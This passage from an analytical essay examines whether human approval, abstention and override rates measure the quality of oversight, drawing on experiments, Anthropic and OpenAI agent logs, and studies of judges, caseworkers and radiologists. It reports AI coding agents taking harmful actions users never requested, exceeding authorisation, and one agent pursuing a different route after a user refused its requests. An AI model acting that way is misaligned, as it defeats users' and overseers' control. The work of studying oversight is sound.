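Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds they saw the results of their first three solutions, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Success rates also varied by task, from 8 to 75 per cent. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

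After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. Of the 43 missed defects with a confidence rating, 34 (79 per cent) had a rating of 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second).

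People abstain only when they feel unsure. If the participants had been able to escalate tasks to a more experienced programmer, and had done so whenever their confidence was 3 or lower, they would have escalated 9 of those 43 faulty solutions and submitted the other 34. To catch more, they would have had to escalate work they felt confident about, which would have included most of the correct work.

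The experiment had no such button, but participants could do something close to asking for evidence. Before handing over the code, they could run tests of their own, reread the requirements or question the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far these efforts got in each round:

| Silent-defect tasks in which participants... | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| made any check beyond the compulsory one | 33 (92%) | 32 (91%) |
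| checked a risk specific to the task | 18 (50%) | 22 (63%) |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 (42%) | 20 (57%) |
| recognised the defect | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
| fixed the defect, by any route | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

The share of defects fixed nearly doubled between the rounds, but the share of tasks with an extra check barely moved, so an organisation that counted extra checks would have missed the improvement. In 23 of the 71 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five others, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. The improvement in the second round was statistically clear for recognising and fixing defects, but not for the two steps before them.

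The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they caught the silent defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how much longer the successful reviewers spent looking. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent), which is compatible with reading and thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish success from failure.

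Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat useful, mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. If this holds elsewhere, a manager may learn more from a change in one clerk's habits than from comparing clerks with each other.

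A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. A reviewer's threshold may depend on the last few cases she saw, in which case a monthly abstention rate would average over large swings.

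### Knowing when not to answer

Psychologists have long studied the option to withhold an answer. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) divides the decision whether to answer into two steps, called monitoring and control. In monitoring, people estimate how likely their best answer is to be right. In control, they give the answer only if this estimate reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on what people gain from right answers and lose from wrong ones, as in Chow's rule.

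In the first experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and state their confidence in each answer. The second time, they could skip questions. This design shows how people would have answered the questions they skipped, which an ordinary review log does not.

Students who had to recall the answers without a list of choices got 46.7 per cent right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, and won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, 76.4 per cent of the answers they gave were right. Only about 1 per cent of answers changed between the two tests, so accuracy rose because the answers they withheld were mostly wrong, not because their knowledge had improved.

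A second group won one shekel for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. At these stakes, a student should answer only when at least 91 per cent sure, compared with 50 per cent under the milder penalty. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that students' average threshold was 84 per cent under the heavy penalty and 61 per cent under the mild one, so students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. The heavy penalty made students abstain more often but did not make them better at judging their own answers. Their accuracy in the recall test rose to 88.1 per cent, but they also withheld more answers that would have been right.

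The results so far support the hope that people who can abstain will do so on the right cases, but the second experiment shows that they often don't on "deceptive" questions, which tend to bring a wrong answer confidently to mind. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, many people say Sydney. Thirty students answered 90 questions, 30 of them deceptive. The option to skip raised accuracy from 27.9 to 75.0 per cent on standard questions but only from 11.8 to 21.0 per cent on deceptive ones, although students lost money whenever they got more wrong than right.

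Difficulty doesn't explain the failure on the deceptive questions, even though they were harder. Koriat and Goldsmith combined standard and very difficult questions into a set on which students scored 11.2 per cent when they had to answer, about the same as on the deceptive questions. When the students could skip questions, they reached 63.0 per cent on that set. They usually knew they had no answer to the very difficult questions, but they believed their wrong answers to the deceptive ones.

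Students applied similar thresholds to both kinds of question, about 68 per cent for standard questions and 63 per cent for deceptive ones. The published averages imply that they also withheld similar shares of their answers, roughly 70 per cent for standard questions and roughly 65 per cent for deceptive ones. Yet three-quarters of the answers they gave to standard questions were right, compared with about a fifth for deceptive ones.

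Fraud resembles the deceptive questions. A forger copies the supplier's usual invoice so that the clerk won't doubt it, and an attacker hides a harmful command among routine ones for the same reason. A clerk with a sensible threshold could query every payment that seemed odd to her and still approve the forgeries. Her abstention rate would mostly reflect how many honest suppliers had untidy paperwork.

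*No Special K!* (2007) models the decision differently, using signal detection theory to measure people's willingness to answer separately from their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In two experiments, participants answered questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American university entrance exam, and also gave best guesses to the questions they had skipped. Either model requires this kind of information about withheld answers. A company could collect it by asking each clerk who escalates a payment what she would have decided on her own, then comparing her answer with the eventual outcome.

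### When abstaining is the easy answer

Survey research gives a reason to doubt that abstaining takes effort, an assumption that partly supports the case for watching the abstention rate. Many survey designers offer a "no opinion" option so that people without a view don't have to invent one, but the option also lets people who have a view avoid the work of forming an answer. Survey researchers call this kind of shortcut satisficing, which means doing just enough to get by.

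Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the two explanations with nine experiments in three household surveys. The no-opinion option appealed most to respondents with the least cognitive skill, as measured by education. The researchers concluded that it discouraged people from working out and expressing opinions they held. It reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest.

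The evidence has limits. The interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) argues that the conclusion is due for reassessment, though it accepts that people may satisfice on some issues. Survey respondents also have less at stake than clerks, and their opinions cannot be checked against a correct answer.

Even so, the experiments show that it matters how much effort abstaining takes compared with approving. If a review screen has an "unsure" button beside the "approve" button, and someone else deals with whatever the clerk marks unsure, a tired clerk can press either without reading the invoice, so her abstention rate might rise as her attention falls. The company could require her to write a specific question with each abstention, which would make careless ones rarer. But it would also make abstaining more work for a clerk with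 a real but vague doubt, and Chow's rule implies that she should then abstain less often.

### When bad cases are rare

In most review queues, bad cases are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that rarity alone makes people miss more targets in visual search, such as weapons in X-rays of bags. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies finding that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent or more.

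The low-prevalence effect also occurs in professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had mammographers, the specialists who read breast X-rays, examine the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30 per cent when the cancers were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent when cancers were common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that other studies found the effect in airport screeners and drivers.

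Detection may depend on how rare each kind of target is. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed a very large set of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent. A clerk who often catches duplicate invoices may therefore miss the one forged invoice she sees in a year, and an overall catch rate would not show the difference.

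Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's sensitivity showed no consistent change, but their cut-off for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations on the scale used to compare the studies. That average is probably too high. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

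A change in a reviewer's cut-off shows up clearly in the abstention rate. In the earlier example, when Ruth began to miss most of the bad cases, her rate fell only from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent because she still held back as many good cases as before. If she instead raised her cut-off by one standard deviation, under the same signal detection model she would catch about 6 of the 20 bad cases and hold back only about 3 good ones. Her abstention rate would fall to 0.9 per cent, and her manager would almost certainly notice.

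The manager would still have to find out why. Such a drop could be the right response if fraud had become rarer, but not if fraud were as common as ever or if a single miss did enormous harm. *Even expert mammographers* makes a similar point about cancer screening, where a response to rarity that works well in most of life may be wrong.

Mind wandering would also lower the abstention rate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If Ruth approved every second case without looking, she would hold back about half as many cases, both good and bad, and her abstention rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent. By contrast, many participants who missed the silent defects in *Looks Fine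 to Me* had been checking, and a count of their checks would have looked normal.

The shift in cut-off was larger in studies where people got feedback after every trial on whether they had been right. When almost every trial confirms that there was nothing to find, people learn to expect nothing. Most reviewers get no such feedback. A clerk, for example, may hear about a fraudulent payment months later or never. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the shift in ordinary work.

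Without feedback, the shift can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories. When one category became rarer and nobody told them whether they were right, people began to include items in it they would previously have left out. A clerk who did the same would respond to a fall in fraud by querying invoices she used to consider normal. Her abstention rate could then hold steady while the AI system improved, because false alarms would replace the frauds she no longer saw. In visual search, however, withholding feedback has not reliably produced this reversal.

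Giving people a chance to change their minds has helped in at least one setting. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous response, and many caught mistakes a moment after responding too quickly. A short delay before an approved payment leaves the bank would give a clerk the same chance, but only for errors she notices herself.

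Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when the group inserted short bursts of trials, in which targets were common and people received feedback, between long stretches without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, so a company that used them on its reviewers should expect the abstention rate to rise even if the AI system's work had not changed.

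## What the logs of deployed AI agents show

Companies that sell AI agents have records of far more reviews than any experiment could produce. The records show what people approved, refused and interrupted, but seldom whether an approved action was bad. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, including Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026.

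### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code users can turn off permission prompts and approve every action automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (each lasting from the user's message until the agent stops working), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

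Anthropic thinks that many experienced users who stopped approving each step had changed how they oversee agents, not given up oversight. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and stop it when it goes wrong. Similarly, a clerk could stop approving payments one at a time and instead watch the day's list and pull out any that look odd. She might catch more fraud this way, because she could see, for example, that three suppliers had all moved to the same new bank account.

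Users' accounts suggest that both explanations are true of some people. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their work with coding agents. In the survey, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3 per cent said they check the result once it has finished. But 40.2 per cent said they let it run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee described hoping for the best. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may do all of these at different times.

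The log doesn't show which explanation applies. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. The heaviest users may also have worked differently from other users, even at the beginning. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

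Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19 per cent, users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

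Interruptions rise from 5 per cent of turns among new users to 9 per cent among long-standing users, but the rate per action may fall. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each message led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If the same figures hold for new and long-standing users, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and long-standing users about 0.75 times. The comparison is rough, because knowing a subject is different from having used the tool for months, but it shows that experienced users could interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of the agent's actions.

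Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. Anthropic welcomes this fall, and also sees the higher interruption rate among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but the fall is reassuring only because the success rate also rose.

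### When the agent asks first

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of the stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. A user who has just answered such a question has less reason to interrupt, so a new model that asks more questions could lower the interruption rate even if the users themselves had not changed.

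Independent logs show a different pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The difference might be because these developers are early adopters or because the logs come from later months.

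Users objected far more often after the agent had finished than while it was working. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46 per cent of prompts, according to a language model's labels. With interruptions included, users objected in about half of all turns. A company could therefore report an intervention rate of 5 per cent or 50 per cent from the same log, depending on which objections it counted.

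The higher figure is no better an indicator of how safe the code is. Baumann and colleagues found that people objected at similar rates whether they shared the coding with the agent or left virtually all of it to the agent. Yet software that scans for known weaknesses found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, and 0.15 when the work was shared. Although the vulnerability figures also include agents other than Claude Code, and the tasks may have differed, a manager who tracked only objections would have missed this threefold difference.

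### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. The company suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex. If so, they still pay attention to some of what the agent shows them.

Part of the gap must come from what users are being asked to decide. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A user probably has a view on the choice a plan presents, but a command is usually a detail she has left to the agent. Frequency probably matters too. Each message led to around 10 actions on average, so the agent has many more occasions to ask about a command than to present a plan. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that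 having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

Timing also matters, because rejecting a plan before work starts disrupts little, while refusing a command halfway through a task can hold up everything that depends on it. Under Chow's rule, even a perfectly attentive user should be less willing to refuse when refusing is more disruptive. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design, so neither the 39 per cent nor the 3 per cent measures harm prevented.

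An organisation that pooled prompts and plans could see its rejection rate change even if its staff reviewed them as carefully as before. Suppose its staff reject 3 per cent of prompts and 39 per cent of plans. With 50 prompts for every plan, the combined rejection rate is 3.7 per cent. If the agent starts presenting a plan for every 5 prompts, the rate rises to 9 per cent.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of prompts. Taken with the August figure, this would mean that the share of prompts users refused fell from 7 to 3 per cent in five months. Approval fatigue could produce such a fall, but so could better commands or an influx of new users. Anthropic gives no period, population or method of counting for either figure, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

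### Actions that never reach a person

A rejection rate covers only the requests that people see. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent of users had rules that allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules that allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can.

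Someone who turns the prompts off drops out of the approval rate rather than pushing it towards 100 per cent, because her agent's actions no longer count as refusals or towards the total. Suppose a team receives 1,000 prompts a week and refuses 30, a rejection rate of 3 per cent. It then writes a rule allowing all Python commands, which accounted for 600 of the prompts and 6 of the refusals. The next week's log contains 400 prompts and 24 refusals. The rejection rate has doubled to 6 per cent, although the team now reviews fewer than half as many actions and refuses fewer.

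Smaller choices have the same effect. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can approve a type of action once or for the rest of the session. A user who chooses the second option answers only one prompt, no matter how many similar actions follow in that session.

The only other comparable figures found come from OpenAI, and they describe an automated reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. To act outside the sandbox, Codex needs approval, which a second model can give in place of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which denied 7. Codex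 found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. The reviewer therefore denied about 1 per cent of the requests it reviewed, or 0.07 per cent of all actions, and Codex consulted the user on 0.03 per cent of all actions.

Trębacz and colleagues present an approval rate of about 99 per cent as evidence that the reviewing model is convenient to use, whereas Anthropic treats 97 per cent as a warning that people have stopped reading. Approval rates alone can't justify such different conclusions, but the share of bad actions each reviewer stops might. OpenAI's reviewing model denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted, while the human testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. These rates aren't directly comparable because the cases differed, but they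 show that a reviewer can approve nearly everything and still stop most bad actions.

Organisations can recover part of the missing denominator. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the documentation for Claude Code's logs, describes one event for each permission decision, including those the software makes without asking anyone, and another for each change of permission mode. A company could use these events to calculate the share of actions that a person reviewed, and report it alongside the rejection rate. The calculation would be crude, because the label "config" covers decisions that follow from a broad rule, from a session that bypasses permission checks or from the harmlessness of the action, so a routine file search would carry the same label as a dangerous command that a careless rule let through.

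The mix of approval prompts that users see has since changed again. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks actions in place of the user. Manual approvals return only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, although the agent may also ask the user directly after a block. The remaining prompts will therefore come disproportionately from sessions in which something has already gone wrong. People may well refuse a larger share of them, but that would be weak evidence that they had become more careful.

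### Harmful actions in flagged sessions

Anthropic supported the change by comparing harm in real use, which is more direct evidence about the quality of oversight than any approval rate. The comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions, the agent took an action scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the sessions in auto mode. The gap persisted at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

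These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged manually approved or auto mode sessions. Suppose it flags 100 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. At 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, about 6 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Auto mode's advantage disappears once its sessions are about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Without the flagging rates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they are.

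Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. People working on live databases may have preferred manual approval because their work was risky, in which case the task could explain some of the harm. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in either group, so it is unclear how much of the gap could be chance. It also does not say whether the manual group included people whose broad rules let most commands through without a prompt. If the group did include them, some of the harm came from actions nobody had reviewed.

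Some human refusals prevent harm. For an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised, from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The March 2026 classifier would have allowed 17 per cent of them, or about 9, so Anthropic warned that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

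A more direct test of the abstention rate would compare users within the manually approved sessions. If those who refused more prompts had fewer harmful actions in their sessions, after adjusting for the riskiness of their tasks, that would be some evidence that the rate measures oversight. Anthropic's published figures do not include this comparison.

### Responses the logs do not separate

None of these figures is an abstention rate. Claude Code logs each decision as "accept" or "reject", and if a user dismisses a prompt without answering it, the log records a rejection. Cowork, another Anthropic agent, logs the same two values. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists five results for Codex: approved, approved with an amendment, approved for the session, denied and aborted. An aborted request is the closest to an abstention, but the user may have had a doubt or may have given up on the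 task. We found no deployment that logs escalation or a request for more evidence as a separate response.

People do ask for evidence, even if the log records it as something else. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who responds to an agent's deletion request by asking for the reason and, if it is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. A log that records only approvals and rejections would probably count this as a rejection. The 3 per cent of prompts that Claude Code users reject may therefore include an unknown number of abstentions.

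A refusal also may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result. The same practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that developers let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If users can only refuse single actions, a log can contain a refusal for every dangerous command they noticed even though the agent achieved the same result by other means.

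## Whether people who overrule an algorithm are right

AI agent logs show how often users refuse an action, but rarely whether they were right to refuse. Courts, hospitals, employers and child-welfare agencies have used simpler algorithms long enough for researchers to check whether people were right to overrule them. People in these settings mostly override a recommendation rather than decline to decide, so the evidence applies only indirectly to abstention.

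Overrides are difficult to check because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can see. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for his trial only if the judge releases him. If a judge detains people against an algorithm's advice, the court's records look the same whether she is preventing crimes or locking up people who would have caused no trouble. A company has the same problem when a clerk rejects a payment and nobody establishes whether it was genuine.

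### Child-welfare calls with wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a way to avoid the problem. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the call as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

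The fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score for every call up to December 2017. They could then tell which scores had been wrong, even for calls that nobody had investigated, without knowing what happened to any child.

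Workers screened in 66 per cent of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the fault had marked by mistake. They overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken marks and somewhat less than 34 per cent of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not very well.

The workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Calls that should have been mandatory were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw. The results of the investigations mostly supported the workers' decisions. The agency provided services after more than half of the underestimated calls they screened in from that range, compared with 15 per cent of the other calls they screened in from it. This comparison covers only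 investigated calls, so it can't show how many children the workers missed.

Workers screened in about 45 per cent of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But the tool changed which calls they chose. Among calls that the tool would mark as mandatory, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers still heard the call and could open the family's records, which still held the correct information. The workers had also learned to read those records before the score was introduced, and people hired later might rely on the score more. The study shows that people can notice faulty inputs, which is easier than predicting better than an algorithm that works properly. The recalculated scores are imperfect, because some records changed as cases developed and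 may have contained information the worker did not have during the call.

Immigration officers in the United States responded much less to a change in their tool than staff in Allegheny County did. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, so it began recommending detention far more often. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. The officers may have taken the change as an instruction, whereas the wrong scores in Allegheny County were unintentional.

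### Managers who hired against a test

A high override rate can be a bad sign. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms recruiting for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the maximum number of exceptions possible with their applicants and vacancies.

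The main measure of success was how long hires stayed in the job. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than that of colleagues at the same location hired people who left 6 to 7 per cent sooner, or about a week sooner for a typical worker. Where firms recorded output per hour, these managers' hires were no more productive, so the managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher output.

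Nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but firms sometimes hired a passed-over applicant in a later month. Hoffman and colleagues compared these people with those hired ahead of them. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, a difference that could be chance. Greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed roughly 12 per cent longer than such reds. This is only a partial answer, because people hired later may differ from those the firm never hired.

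The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. The result still held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this should happen less often.

In the researchers' model, managers make more exceptions if they are biased, but also if they know things about the applicants that the test doesn't measure. Telling a prejudiced manager from a perceptive one therefore requires checking how their hires turned out, as well as how often they made exceptions. In these firms, bias and mistakes were common enough that frequent exceptions were associated with worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs.

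### Bail judges at the same release rate

How often bail judges overrode an algorithm did not reliably indicate their skill. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, which gives a clear standard for judging their decisions.

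The researchers could see misconduct only among released defendants. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they used the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so each judge faced a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their defendants show roughly what happens when everyone with such a score goes free. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent.

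Repeating this for different risk scores gave an estimate of the misconduct that would have followed if the algorithm had released as many people as a particular judge did. Holding the release rate equal matters because a lenient judge may override the algorithm to release more people, without disagreeing about who is dangerous. The random assignment matters even more, because without it, best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants would have shown only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

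An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points), and the remaining 10 per cent beat it. On average, judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of judges would have done better by picking at random whom to release, though that estimate is less certain (standard error 14 points). A judge's performance in the first half of her cases helped to predict her performance in the second half, so luck alone does not explain the differences between judges.

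The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't consider. For example, the worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct.

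The less skilled judges also reacted more to alarming cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The more skilled judges' release rate hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues detected no change in misconduct among the defendants the less skilled judges did release. A widely reported fraud could cause a similar burst of caution in an organisation.

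Outside pressure can also change how often people overrule an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct changed little.

A recommendation affects decisions independently of the prediction behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. The predictions of risk had not changed, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision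 for the person making it, perhaps because a judge who follows one faces less blame if things go wrong. A company might therefore reduce overrides just by adding the word "recommended" to its review screen.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

If skill and caution both vary, an organisation can do harm by making everyone's rate the same. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Patients reached radiologists more or less at random, so differences between patients could not explain the large differences in diagnosis rates between radiologists. A missed pneumonia often came to light when the patient returned soon afterwards.

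Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu explain that less skilled radiologists sensibly lower their threshold for diagnosis to compensate, knowing that a missed pneumonia is worse than an unnecessary diagnosis.

Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia, and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Under the signal detection model described earlier, a skilled radiologist (d′ of 2.5) minimizes harm by diagnosing pneumonia in 192 patients, and misses 10 cases. A less skilled one (d′ of 1) minimizes harm by diagnosing it in 385, and still misses 27. If the hospital orders the less skilled radiologist to diagnose only 192, her false alarms fall from 312 to about 142, but her misses rise from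 27 to 50. The total harm, measured in false alarms, rises from about 584 to about 642.

The same reasoning applies to abstention. If missing a bad case does serious harm, a reviewer who struggles to tell good cases from bad should abstain more often than an expert. Her high abstention rate would be a sign of limited skill, but also the right response to it. Training might lower the rate safely, but telling her to escalate less would probably let more bad cases through.

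### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital software often warns doctors about a prescription, for example because the patient has an allergy or the dose seems too high. Doctors can override the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. To judge whether an override was right, researchers have pharmacists or doctors read the patient's record and compare the decision with clinical guidelines. The reviewers don't need to know what would have happened if the doctor had obeyed the alert, but their verdict depends on how complete the record is.

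Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Across these studies, doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy warnings were usually judged appropriate, but for warnings about drug interactions the share judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 per cent.

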